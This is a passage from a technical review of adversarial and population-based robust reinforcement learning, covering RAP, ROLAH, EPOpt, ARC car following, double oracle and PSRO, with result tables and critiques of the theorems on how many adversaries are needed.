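On Half-Cheetah, agents trained against five adversaries outscored those trained against one on all eight tests, by 390 to 970 points. Here the spread of scores grew along with the average. On the test with high friction on the floor, head and front shin, the five-adversary agents scored 6880 ± 1090 and the single-adversary agents 5980 ± 290. By the same calculation, that gap is about two and a half standard errors. One standard deviation below the mean, the two methods score almost the same, 5790 and 5690. The population gave better policies on average, but a single training run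 could easily produce a policy no better than one trained against a single adversary.

The results for Ant give little support for training against a population. Five adversaries tied with one on the holdout average, and three beat one by only 66 points. On the four easier tests, three adversaries had a small, consistent lead of about 210 points, but the scores on these tests are so alike that they count as roughly one result. On the four harder tests, one adversary did slightly better, and the standard deviations were often at least as large as the differences between methods. On one of these harder tests, the three-adversary agents scored 210 ± 220 and the single-adversary agents 420 ± 300.

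In 2020, the evidence for RAP was a large gain in part of the Hopper tests and a moderate, noisy one on Half-Cheetah. The seed-swap test on agents with three adversaries also supported RAP, but in later comparisons by Dong and colleagues, RAP often did worse.

### Domain randomization on Half-Cheetah

Domain randomization's failure on Half-Cheetah is odd, because the agent trained on the same range that the validation grid covers. It scored 3864 on that grid, while plain PPO, trained without changes in mass or friction, scored 5659.

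Vinitsky and colleagues found that the domain randomization agent did much better at low friction than at other values and had in effect given up performance on the rest of the range. They attributed this to the objective, which rewards only a good average, but accepted that optimization difficulties were partly to blame. Optimization must have played a part, because the validation score is also an average over the range and the plain PPO agents had a higher one. So a better policy for the domain randomization objective existed, and training failed to find it.

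They then replaced the friction range of 0.1 to 0.9 with 0.5 to 1.5, and domain randomization became the most robust method on Half-Cheetah. The first range excludes the simulator's normal friction, a multiplier of 1, and at its low end the robot has a tenth of its usual grip. Domain randomization may have done worse with that range because the slipperiest rollouts pushed the agent early on into a gait suited to low friction, which small updates could not then change, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

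*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related effect, in which agents lost reward near the extremes of the training range even though they had practised there. Uniformly drawn settings aren't equally difficult, so the share of training spent on hard or nearly impossible cases depends on the range the designer chooses.

Vinitsky and colleagues argue that RAP avoids this problem because the designer doesn't have to choose a range. This is true of training, and the same strength limit of 0.25 worked on all three robots. But they selected the learning rate and other settings by performance on the validation grid, so their RAP agents benefited from a guess about mass and friction. Without that guess, it would be harder to tell a robust agent from one with weak adversaries. On Hopper and Ant, where the guess was good, domain randomization beat RAP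 on both the validation and holdout averages.

The 2026 paper also compares its method with several older ones while varying mass, inertia, friction and motor torque. Outside the training range, plain PPO collapsed, domain randomization declined more slowly, and RARL, which uses a single adversary, was unstable. EPOpt, a variant of domain randomization that trains on the worst-performing fraction of the sampled simulators, was overly cautious. The RARL result agrees with what Vinitsky and colleagues found about single adversaries. But the comparison includes no adversary population, so it does not show whether RAP would have been more stable.

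### The same design in driving

*Adversarially Robust Control* (ARC; Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) uses a very similar design to train a car to follow another car on a highway. Unlike in RAP, the adversary drives the car in front. It tries to make the agent run into that car, and its reward at each step is 1/h, up to a maximum of 100, where h is the headway, the time the agent's car would need to cover the gap at its current speed. To keep every crash avoidable, ARC limits the lead car's speed to between 12 and 30 metres per second and its braking to 6 metres per second squared.

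The agent starts as a small network that has already learned to imitate a commercial simulator's default driver, which keeps a two-second headway. It takes as input the car's speed, its speed relative to the lead car, and the headway, and outputs a single number for the gas or brake pedal.

ARC then runs n copies of the driving environment in parallel, each with its own adversary and all sharing one agent. Each copy computes an update for the agent from its own episodes and sends it to the shared network, while the adversary's update stays within the copy. As in RAP, each adversary learns only from its own episodes and the agent learns from all the episodes, but ARC uses fixed pairings instead of drawing adversaries at random.

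The agent has no reward of its own. The adversary reads the agent's pedal command as one of its inputs, so the adversary's training loss, the quantity it tries to make small, depends on the agent's weights. The agent changes its weights to make that loss larger. This is a substitute for avoiding crashes, and on its own it can produce strange driving. Kuutti and colleagues therefore added a second term, and the agent minimizes

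−L_adv + λ·|a − a₀|

where L_adv is the adversary's loss, a is the agent's command, a₀ is the command that the original imitation policy would have given in the same state, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This term keeps the policy near the original. Because the agent now has an aim besides defeating the adversary, the game is no longer zero-sum.

They tested each finished policy in ordinary highway driving. In a second test, they froze the policy, trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each, and counted the crashes during that training.

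| Training | Average headway, ordinary driving | Crashes, ordinary driving | Crashes against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| 1 frozen adversary, no second term | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| 1 frozen adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2490 |
| 1 learning adversary | 2.02 s | 0 | 1150 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
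| 25 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

(The last column is the average per new adversary. All the rows from the third on include the term that keeps the policy near the original.)

The policy in the second row never crashed because it stayed nearly 600 metres behind the lead car on average. It is perfectly robust by this measure but useless for driving, which is a good reason to report ordinary performance next to any robustness score. With the second term in place, the policy trained against one frozen adversary crashed in almost every episode when it faced new adversaries. Letting the single adversary learn helped, but the policy still crashed more often than the original. Only training against populations improved on the original policy, and using 25 adversaries cut crashes by 90% with no visible loss in ordinary driving performance.

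This is better evidence about exploitability than the 2020 benchmark provides, because the new adversaries trained against the finished policy. The comparison between one and 25 learning adversaries is also fairly well controlled, since both conditions used the same second term and the same total number of episodes. But the crash counts cover each new adversary's whole training, including the early episodes when it was still learning to attack. Against the policy trained with 25 adversaries, the first crash came after 1,146 episodes on average, so a longer attack might have found many more crashes. Kuutti and colleagues also did not try a population without the second term, so it is unclear how much the results with populations depend on it.

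A car-following policy, with three inputs and one output, is also much simpler than a policy for a walking robot. An adversary in the lead car can do little except choose when to brake and speed up, so 25 adversaries may cover most of the useful attacks. On Ant, with eight motors to disturb, three or five adversaries could cover only a small part of the possible attacks, which may be one reason the population helped so little there.

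Training with 50 adversaries gave worse results than training with 25. Kuutti and colleagues had fixed the total at 2,500 training episodes, so each of the 50 adversaries got only about 50 episodes, and they suspect this was too few for the agent to learn to counter each one. *DiffFP* (2025), which trains policies for competitive games and cites ARC as a predecessor, describes a similar problem in methods that build a pool of best responses. With a limited budget, each round of training has to stop early, so the pool fills with under-trained policies.

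## Training only on the adversaries that hurt most

RAP trains the agent equally often against every adversary, however much damage each one does. If one adversary in ten exploits a serious weakness, the agent faces that adversary in about a tenth of its rollouts and can score a high average without fixing the weakness. If the agent trains only against the most damaging adversary, it may instead give up a lot of ordinary performance to survive an attack that would never happen in reality.

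Worst-k selection is a compromise in which the agent trains against only the k most damaging of m adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues suggested it in 2020 as an extension of RAP. In 2023, Dong and colleagues built and tested a version called ROLAH, short for robust reinforcement learning with adversarial herds.

### Between the average and the minimum

Suppose a robot can learn one of three gaits, and ten adversaries attack it. One adversary has found an attack that could not occur in reality, two have found serious and realistic attacks, and seven do little damage. The rewards in this table are invented:

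| Gait | Impossible attack | Each serious attack | Each mild attack | Mean of all ten | Mean of worst three | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 300 | 1200 | 900 | 200 | 0 |
| Steady | 0 | 900 | 900 | 810 | 600 | 0 |
| Cautious | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The fast gait has the best mean, and the cautious gait has the best minimum. The steady gait, which most designers would probably want, is best only on the mean of the worst three scores. The impossible attack still has a third of the weight in that mean. If three adversaries had found it instead of one, the steady gait would score 0 on the worst three and the cautious gait would again be best.

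For a given agent θ, let W be the set of k adversaries against which it earns the least. The worst-k objective is

max over θ, min over φ₁, …, φₘ, of (1/k) Σ over i in W of R(θ, φᵢ)

With k = 1 the agent faces only the worst member of the population, and with k = m the objective is the same as RAP's.

The wind game shows how selection can help with a lopsided population. With two winds at +1 and one at −1, uniform sampling led the agent to c = −1/3 and a worst-case reward of about −1.8. If the agent instead trains only on the two winds that give it the lowest reward, it settles at c = 0 with a worst-case reward of −1, which is the best any fixed correction can do. When c is below 0, those two winds are the −1 wind and one of the +1 winds, which cancel on average, so the agent moves back toward 0. When c is above 0, they are both +1 winds, and training on them lowers c.

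Dong and colleagues illustrate the danger of optimizing only for the worst case with a helicopter controller that has to fly worse in real conditions to cope with physically impossible ones. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* that worst-case training in general often reduces performance when attacks are weak or absent.

But worst-k selection, like RAP, doesn't change the ideal solution. With perfect adversaries, the worst k would all use the most damaging attack, so the best agent would be the same for every k. The protection against impossible attacks therefore lasts only while fewer than k adversaries have found them. ROLAH also keeps training the k most damaging adversaries, which pushes them toward those attacks. A tighter limit on the adversaries' strength would address the problem more directly.

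### The percentile objective

The same compromise had already appeared in domain randomization. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained an agent on the worst fraction ε of randomly drawn simulators. Their objective is the conditional value at risk, a measure that averages only the worst outcomes:

max over θ of E[ R(θ, ξ), given that R(θ, ξ) ≤ Q(θ) ]

Here ξ is the simulator settings, R(θ, ξ) is the agent's expected reward under those settings, and Q(θ) is the reward below which a fraction ε of the simulators fall. The objective is ordinary domain randomization when ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε approaches 0.

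In each iteration, EPOpt draws 240 simulators and runs one rollout in each. It ranks the rollouts by reward, keeps only the worst fraction ε, and updates the agent on those with TRPO. With ε = 0.1, the agent learns from 24 of the 240 rollouts.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tried several values of ε on Hopper, varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. They then tested each policy across a grid of those settings:

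| ε | Mean reward | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 1196 | 984 |
| 0.3 | 3121 | 1635 | 1461 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1833 | 1527 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| 0.05 | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced EPOpt's mean reward by 5% and more than doubled its 10th percentile. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduced both. This is good evidence for an intermediate ε, at least when the disturbances are random simulators. Most of the improvement in the 10th percentile came between 0.2 and 0.1. Dong and colleagues' choice of three adversaries out of ten corresponds roughly to ε = 0.3, where EPOpt's 10th percentile rose by only about 20%. The comparison is loose because an adversary can learn a new attack after the agent adapts to the old one, while a simulator stays the same.

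Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that using a small ε from the start made training unstable. They suggest that an agent updated only on its worst rollouts learns mostly what to avoid and doesn't explore enough to find good behavior. They therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations. ROLAH starts selecting adversaries in the first iteration, but they begin as untrained networks, so the agent probably meets only mild disturbances early on.

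### One iteration of ROLAH

ROLAH starts with one agent and m adversaries, all with random weights. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The program runs the agent against each of the m adversaries and estimates the agent's reward against each.
2. It updates the k adversaries with the lowest estimates, using the rollouts from step 1 with rewards −r. The other m − k adversaries keep their weights.
3. It runs the agent against all m adversaries again and makes a new list of the worst k, which may differ from the first because some adversaries have just changed.
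4. It collects an equal number of rollouts against each adversary on the new list, pools them, and updates the agent on the pool.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can make the updates, and Dong and colleagues used TRPO for their main results. (Their pseudocode subtracts the gradient in the agent's update as well as in the adversaries', which would lower the agent's reward. The objective requires the agent's step to go the other way.)

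EPOpt trains on the rollouts it selects for scoring badly, and some of those did so only because of an unlucky start. Step 4 improves on this because ROLAH selects whole adversaries and then collects new rollouts against them, both good and bad. The estimates in steps 1 and 3 can still be noisy, and if several adversaries are about equally strong, the choice among them is close to random.

Dong and colleagues call RAP the special case of ROLAH with k = m. The two have the same objective in that case, but they train differently. RAP picks a random adversary for each rollout and updates all the networks from the same batch, whereas ROLAH would update the adversaries first and then give the agent an equal number of new rollouts against each.

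For smaller k, most adversaries are idle at any given time. This could be useful, because an idle adversary with an older attack may become one of the worst again once the agent has learned to resist the current worst three. The agent then has to practise against that older attack. But if three adversaries in a population of ten become the worst early on and stay that way, the other seven never train, and the agent practises against only those three. Counting how often each adversary is selected would show which of these happens.

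### Two theorems about the number of adversaries

Dong and colleagues proved two theorems meant to show that a modest number of adversaries is enough. Both are about a fixed set of adversaries that don't learn, so the program only has to estimate one reward per adversary and take the lowest. This is much easier than estimating a gradient over thousands of weights. The theorems concern how close that lowest reward comes to the true worst case over all allowed adversaries.

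Theorem 1 defines the distance between two adversaries as the largest difference between the rewards that any single agent earns against them. A set of adversaries is an ε-packing if every two members are more than ε apart, and the packing is maximal if there is no room for another member. (This ε is a margin of error in reward, unrelated to EPOpt's fraction.) Write r_max for the greatest distance between any two allowed adversaries. The theorem makes two claims:

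- For every agent, the worst member of a maximal ε-packing gives a reward within ε of the true worst case.
- A maximal ε-packing has at least r_max/ε members, rounded up.

The first claim is correct. If the true worst adversary were more than ε from every member of the packing, it could be added, so the packing would not be maximal. Some member must therefore be within ε of it, and replacing the worst adversary with that member changes an agent's reward by at most ε.

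The second claim gives a minimum size for the packing, but showing that a small population is enough would require a maximum. Dong and colleagues conclude from the claim that about 1/ε adversaries are needed for a given accuracy, and they present this as a small number, though the real size can be far larger. Suppose an adversary has D independent settings, each between 0 and 1, and there are D agents, each earning a reward equal to a different setting. Then r_max is 1, and for ε = 0.1 the theorem's figure is 10. Each member of a packing can cover a range of at most 0.2 in each setting, so a maximal packing needs at least 5^D members, which is 25 for two settings and nearly 10 million for ten.

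The stated minimum is also slightly wrong, as this example shows when there is only one setting. Adversaries at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a maximal packing of five, but the theorem requires ten. A packing also isn't always necessary, because in this example an adversary with every setting at 0 is the worst one for all the agents, so a population of one is enough. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many adversaries an agent needs. *Robust Control via Adversarial Training*, a 2024 set of slides by Hsu and Pajic, two of the same researchers, still presents the result as an upper bound.

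Theorem 2 draws m adversaries independently from some probability distribution and considers a single, fixed agent. It makes two assumptions. First, moving an adversary's weights by a distance c changes the agent's reward by at most L_φ·c. Second, the distribution puts a probability of at least L_σ·c within distance c of the worst adversary. A draw within ε/L_φ of the worst adversary is then good enough, and each draw has a probability of at least p = (L_σ/L_φ)·ε of landing there. All m draws miss with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it's enough that

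m ≥ log δ / log(1 − (L_σ/L_φ)·ε)

If L_σ/L_φ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each draw succeeds with probability 0.05, so 59 adversaries are enough. With ten adversaries, the number Dong and colleagues used, all ten draws could miss about 60% of the time.

The mathematics is sound, but the second assumption is very strong. It says that the probability of an adversary falling within a given distance of the worst one shrinks only in proportion to that distance, as it would if adversaries differed along a single line. If they differ in ten independent directions, the probability shrinks roughly as the tenth power of the distance. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05 to the tenth power raises the required number of adversaries from 59 to about 3 × 10¹³. Networks of the size used in the experiments, with three layers of 256 units, have more than 130,000 weights. Many different weights produce nearly the same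 behavior, so the effective number of directions is surely much smaller, but there is no reason to expect only one.

Dong and colleagues accept that neither theorem is practical to apply. Checking whether two adversaries are ε apart would mean comparing them against every possible agent, and nobody knows how to build a distribution concentrated near the worst adversary, so they let the adversaries learn instead. This is sensible, but the theorems no longer cover the method, because learning adversaries are neither fixed nor independent, and nothing in ROLAH's updates keeps them apart.

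### Results with ten adversaries

The case for ROLAH therefore depends on the experiments. Dong and colleagues tested it on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with m = 10 and k = 3, and compared it with plain TRPO, a single adversary (RARL) and RAP. Their adversaries applied forces to chosen points on the body, as in the 2017 experiments by Pinto and colleagues, whereas the 2020 RAP experiments used action noise.

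For the hardest test, they froze each finished policy and trained a fresh adversary to minimize its reward, repeating this with ten random seeds. The rewards are normalized, and higher is better:

| Task and test | No adversary | 1 adversary | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, fresh adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
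| Half-Cheetah, fresh adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, fresh adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

ROLAH scored highest against fresh adversaries on all three robots, with about twice the next-best score on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. Testing against fresh adversaries is much more demanding than the seed swaps of 2020. ROLAH also did best, or tied for best, under random action noise. When Dong and colleagues varied mass and friction, ROLAH clearly led on Hopper and Half-Cheetah and was competitive on Walker2d.

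Part of ROLAH's lead over RAP comes from a higher undisturbed score. On Hopper, RAP kept 83% of its undisturbed score against the fresh adversary, and ROLAH kept 88%. On Walker2d, they kept 79% and 81%. ROLAH kept a much larger share only on Half-Cheetah, 60% against RAP's 32%. The lead is still useful to a designer, who cares about the final reward, but on Hopper and Walker2d it seems to come more from a better gait than from better resistance to attack.

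The undisturbed scores also show little of the over-caution that worst-k selection is meant to correct. If training against one adversary made agents too cautious, they should score lower than plain TRPO when nothing disturbs them. Their scores were about the same on Hopper and Walker2d and slightly lower on Half-Cheetah. A direct test would keep ten adversaries and compare k = 1, 3 and 10, as Rajeswaran and colleagues compared values of ε, but Dong and colleagues' main comparison uses only k = 3.

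It's hard to tell how reliable the differences are. Against fresh adversaries on Half-Cheetah, ROLAH scored 0.52 ± 0.21 and RAP 0.24 ± 0.36, so the ranges overlap a good deal. RAP's reported spread on undisturbed Hopper is ±0. Ten separately trained agents would almost certainly differ by more than that, as the Hopper agents did in 2020, so some of the spreads may come from repeated tests of the same policy. If so, they understate how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

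### Updating every adversary

On Hopper, Dong and colleagues also tested ROLAH-all, a variant that updates all ten adversaries in every iteration instead of only the worst three. Against a fresh adversary, ROLAH-all scored 0.63 ± 0.22, compared with 0.84 ± 0.14 for normal ROLAH. Without disturbance, ROLAH-all scored 0.86 and normal ROLAH 0.95. ROLAH-all agents even did badly against the worst adversary from their own training run.

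This result counts against the idea that RAP fails because it dilutes the worst case. ROLAH-all differs from normal ROLAH only in which adversaries learn, and the agent still trains on the worst three. If dilution were RAP's main problem, ROLAH-all should have beaten RAP, but it scored slightly lower, 0.63 against 0.70. Training the agent on only the worst three did not help by itself, and most of the gain on Hopper seems to come from leaving seven adversaries unchanged in each iteration.

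One possible reason is that updating fewer adversaries makes the population easier to learn from. When all ten improve at once, the agent faces the worst three of ten changing opponents and may never catch up. That would explain why the agent lost to its own adversaries, and it fits Tessler and colleagues' finding that performance dropped when the adversary received more updates than the agent. Alternatively, leaving some adversaries unchanged may preserve a variety of attacks that constant updating would erase.

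A control that updates three randomly chosen adversaries in each iteration, but still trains the agent on the worst three, would help separate these explanations. If it worked as well as ROLAH, the benefit would come from updating the adversaries more slowly, and picking the most damaging ones to update would be unnecessary. The ablation covers only one robot and its spreads are wide, so it justifies running this control but not drawing a firm conclusion.

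### Results with PPO

The ranking of the older methods changes when PPO replaces TRPO. The scores against fresh adversaries were:

| Task | 1 adversary | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

On Hopper, training against a single adversary worked as well as ROLAH and far better than RAP, which barely improved on plain PPO's score of 0.65. Under random action noise, RAP scored only 0.53 on Hopper, compared with 0.94 for a single adversary, but it had the highest score on Walker2d, 0.99.

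ROLAH kept its lead on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with both algorithms, which counts in its favour, but its Half-Cheetah score has a spread of ±0.43 and its Walker2d score ±0.37. The Hopper result also differs from the 2020 benchmark, in which PPO agents trained against three adversaries clearly outscored those trained against one. That benchmark used a different kind of adversary and tested changes in friction, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit of a uniformly sampled population depends heavily on the set-up.

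### How RAP was run

Dong and colleagues ran RAP under conditions quite unlike those of the original experiments:

| | Original RAP, 2020 | RAP in the ROLAH comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 3 or 5 | 10 |
| Batch size, in environment steps | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Iterations | 700 | 500 |
| Disturbance | action noise | forces on the body |

If the listed batch size is the total for each update, a batch holds only four full-length rollouts, so at most four of RAP's ten adversaries can learn from each update. Over the whole run, the agent would get 2 million environment steps, compared with 70 million in 2020, and each adversary would get about 200,000, compared with at least 14 million. If the batch size instead means 4,000 steps per adversary, RAP would have had 20 million steps, still less than a third of the 2020 total.

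A small batch should hurt RAP more than ROLAH, because RAP spreads its rollouts over ten adversaries and ROLAH concentrates its updates on three. Ten was probably a poor choice for RAP anyway, because when Vinitsky and colleagues varied the population size on Hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries and then generally declined.

RAP's undisturbed score of 0.43 on Walker2d, about half that of plain TRPO, also suggests that something went wrong in training. We can't learn much about how well uniform sampling protects against attacks from an agent that walks this badly even when undisturbed. With PPO, RAP scored 0.90 on the same undisturbed task.

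ROLAH may also have had more data. In every iteration, it runs the agent against all ten adversaries twice before collecting the agent's training rollouts. The first pass ranks the adversaries and provides the data for updating the three selected, while the second only ranks all ten again. If Dong and colleagues matched the methods by number of iterations, ROLAH used more simulation than RAP. It would be fairer to run RAP with three adversaries, choose each method's settings separately, and give both the same total environment steps, including those ROLAH uses for ranking. The experiments show that ROLAH beats RAP with ten adversaries and small batches, but not that it beats RAP as Vinitsky and colleagues ran it.

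### Later versions and related methods

By 2024 the method had been renamed ROSE, and the paper was still under review. In their slides, Hsu and Pajic describe tests on five MuJoCo robots and add a comparison with M2TD3, a worst-case method that is given the list of uncertain simulator parameters in advance. ROSE did better in most of the tests with disturbances, even without that information. They also report that the benefit of using several adversaries is "not obvious" when the agent chooses from a discrete list of actions instead of a continuous range.

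Dong and colleagues (2025) train the agent to raise a lower quantile of its reward, which is close to the percentile objective. But a quantile is only the cut-off, whereas EPOpt averages everything below it. If the worst 5% of rollouts fall from a reward of 500 to 0, the 10% quantile may not change, while the average of the worst 10% drops sharply. Dong and colleagues' full method needs a lot of computation, and they also offer a simplified version that they found to be only slightly worse.

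*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses a softer form of selection over a set of simulators. It gives each simulator a Boltzmann weight, which increases smoothly as the agent's reward falls, rather than keeping only the worst k. In the standard form, the weight of simulator i is proportional to exp(−Rᵢ/T), where Rᵢ is the agent's reward in that simulator and T is a temperature chosen by the designer. At T = 500, a simulator in which the agent earns 500 less gets about 2.7 times the weight. A very high temperature gives uniform sampling, and a very low one leaves only the worst simulator. Smooth weights avoid a problem with worst-k selection, where a tiny change in estimated reward can move an adversary from full weight to none. The same weights could be applied to a population of adversaries, although best-response methods compute their weights from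 a table of payoffs.

It may also be possible to do without trained adversaries. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that finding the worst adversary for a fixed agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, which requires its own samples and computation. Its method instead has the agent estimate future reward by assuming the worst allowed change to its action at every step. This removes the risk of training against a weak adversary, but it optimizes only for the worst case, so an unrealistic limit on the disturbances could still make the agent too cautious.

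## Adding adversaries one at a time as best responses

RAP and ROLAH keep training a fixed number of adversaries. When an adversary learns a new attack, it usually loses its old one, and the agent may then forget how to resist the old attack. Another family of methods freezes and keeps each trained adversary while adding new ones over time.

### Snapshots of past opponents

The way to grow a population with the least computation is to save snapshots of the opponent's weights at intervals during ordinary training. For each rollout, the program draws one of these snapshots as the opponent. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots against each other in games such as sumo wrestling. When the robots trained against only the latest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never caught up.

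They also tested how far back the snapshots should go. At iteration v, the program drew opponents uniformly from iterations δv to v, so δ = 1 means only the latest opponent and δ = 0 means the whole history. They trained sumo wrestlers with four values of δ and matched them against each other:

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid, average win rate | Ant, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
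| Last fifth of training (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Last half of training (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

(Many bouts ended in a draw, so the win rates don't average 50%.)

Training against the latest version alone was worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best δ differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid just falls over and gives its opponent nothing to learn from. They seem to have trained only one wrestler per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

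One of their other tests is closer to disturbance training. They took a humanoid trained in sumo and pushed it with wind, which it had not encountered in training. At the weakest force it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. At three times that force, the averages were 123 and 95. Fighting an opponent evidently improved its general balance, but because the test compares sumo with walking, we can't tell from it how much the snapshots contributed.

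*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI's refinement for a video game. The agents played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and 20% against past versions. Each past version had a score that fell when the current agent beat it, and versions with low scores were rarely chosen. This resembles worst-k selection, except that the old opponents no longer learn. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains fighting robots whose bodies also change, still uses the simpler rule with δ.

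Training against snapshots doesn't remove the overfitting. Gleave and colleagues used a blocker lying on the ground to defeat a runner that Bansal and colleagues had trained this way. A snapshot only captures how the opponent behaved at one point in training, so hundreds of snapshots may contain nearly the same attack, and none contains an attack that the opponent never tried.

### Double oracle in the wind game

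A more deliberate method adds a policy only if it beats what the other side currently does. McMahan, Gordon and Blum applied this idea in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) to a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors. Their algorithm is called double oracle because each side has an oracle, a procedure that returns its best response to any mixture of opponents.

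The wind game, with reward −(w + c)², shows how it works. The agent starts with one correction, c = −1, and the adversary with one wind, w = +1. The payoff table grows as each side adds policies:

| | w = +1 (at the start) | w = −1 (added in round 1) |
|---|---|---|
| c = −1 (at the start) | 0 | −4 |
| c = +1 (added in round 2) | −4 | 0 |
| c = 0 (added in round 3) | −1 | −1 |

1. The table has a single entry, so both mixtures are trivial and the agent earns 0. The agent can't improve on that. The adversary's best response to c = −1 is w = −1, which lowers the reward to −4.
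2. With two winds to choose from, the adversary puts 100% of its weight on w = −1. The agent's best response is c = +1, which brings the reward back to 0.
3. The table is now two by two, and at equilibrium each side gives 50% to each of its policies. The agent's expected reward is −2. Its best response to a wind that is equally likely to come from either side is c = 0, which earns −1.
4. The agent now puts 100% of its weight on c = 0. If the adversary stays at 50% for each wind, neither side can improve, and the algorithm stops.

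The first two rounds repeat the cycle that a single adversary gets stuck in. The cycle ends in round 3 because the old wind is still in the payoff table, and the equilibrium gives it weight again.

Double oracle adds each new adversary as a response to the current mixture of agents and leaves the earlier adversaries unchanged. It works best when each adversary is perfect, whereas RAP's population would collapse into copies of one attack if its adversaries were perfect.

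In round 4, the agent earns −1 with c = 0 whatever the wind, so the table alone allows any adversary mixture that gives each wind a probability between 25% and 75%. If the solver returned 75% for w = +1, the agent could earn −0.75 with c = −0.5, and the algorithm would add that correction and continue. The agent's strategy is already optimal, but the algorithm can't confirm this until it has also settled the adversary's mixture. With a continuous range of corrections, it may keep getting closer to the solution without reaching it, so in practice one stops it within a set margin of error.

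In a game with finitely many policies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, since there are only so many policies to add. It may have to add all of them, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses every move. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that in some games played over many steps, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

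### From exact to learned best responses

Nobody can compute an exact best response for a walking robot. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning and called the result Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). Applied to disturbances, one round goes like this:

1. The program runs every agent against every adversary and enters the average rewards in a payoff table.
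2. It computes a mixture for each side from the table, usually the Nash equilibrium.
3. It trains a new agent against frozen adversaries, drawing one from the adversaries' mixture for each rollout. It also trains a new adversary against frozen agents drawn from the agents' mixture.
4. It adds both new policies to the populations and starts the next round.

Because the opponents in step 3 are frozen, training each new policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In RAP, by contrast, the agent trains against adversaries that change after every batch.

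Step 2 can also use weights other than the equilibrium's. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, the two sides take turns responding to each other, as in the cycling version of the wind game. Weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play, a much older method from game theory.

The equilibrium can itself cause overfitting, because the agent doesn't train against policies with zero weight. In round 2 of the wind game, the agent trained only against w = −1, so the new correction was as one-sided as the old one. To prevent this, Lanctot and colleagues give each policy a minimum probability of γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.4, the value that brought them closest to equilibrium in a small poker game, each of the two winds would get at least 20%. The agent would then learn c = +0.6 in round 2, with a worst case of −2.56 instead of −4. Bighashdel and colleagues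 list several later remedies, such as mixing the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or with the mixtures from earlier rounds.

Lanctot and colleagues tested the method with the partner-swapping experiment that later inspired the seed-swap test. Two agents play laser tag in a small grid world, and each scores a point for tagging the other. The first column of results is for pairs that simply learned together, and the other two are for a parallel version of PSRO that trains all its rounds at once. The figures give the share of the pair's combined reward that disappeared when agents from different training runs met:

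| Map | Agents trained in pairs | PSRO mixture | Last PSRO policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

PSRO removed most of the loss on every map. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole mixture is important when the agents are used, but their figures support this on only two of the three maps. On the third, the last policy alone lost slightly less, which is encouraging for a designer who wants to put a single policy on a robot.

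PSRO takes a lot of computation because each new policy has to learn the task again. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the best responses with fewer samples, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to do without the game simulations. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes another variant for zero-sum games, which include most adversarial training.

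### Disturbances that change slowly

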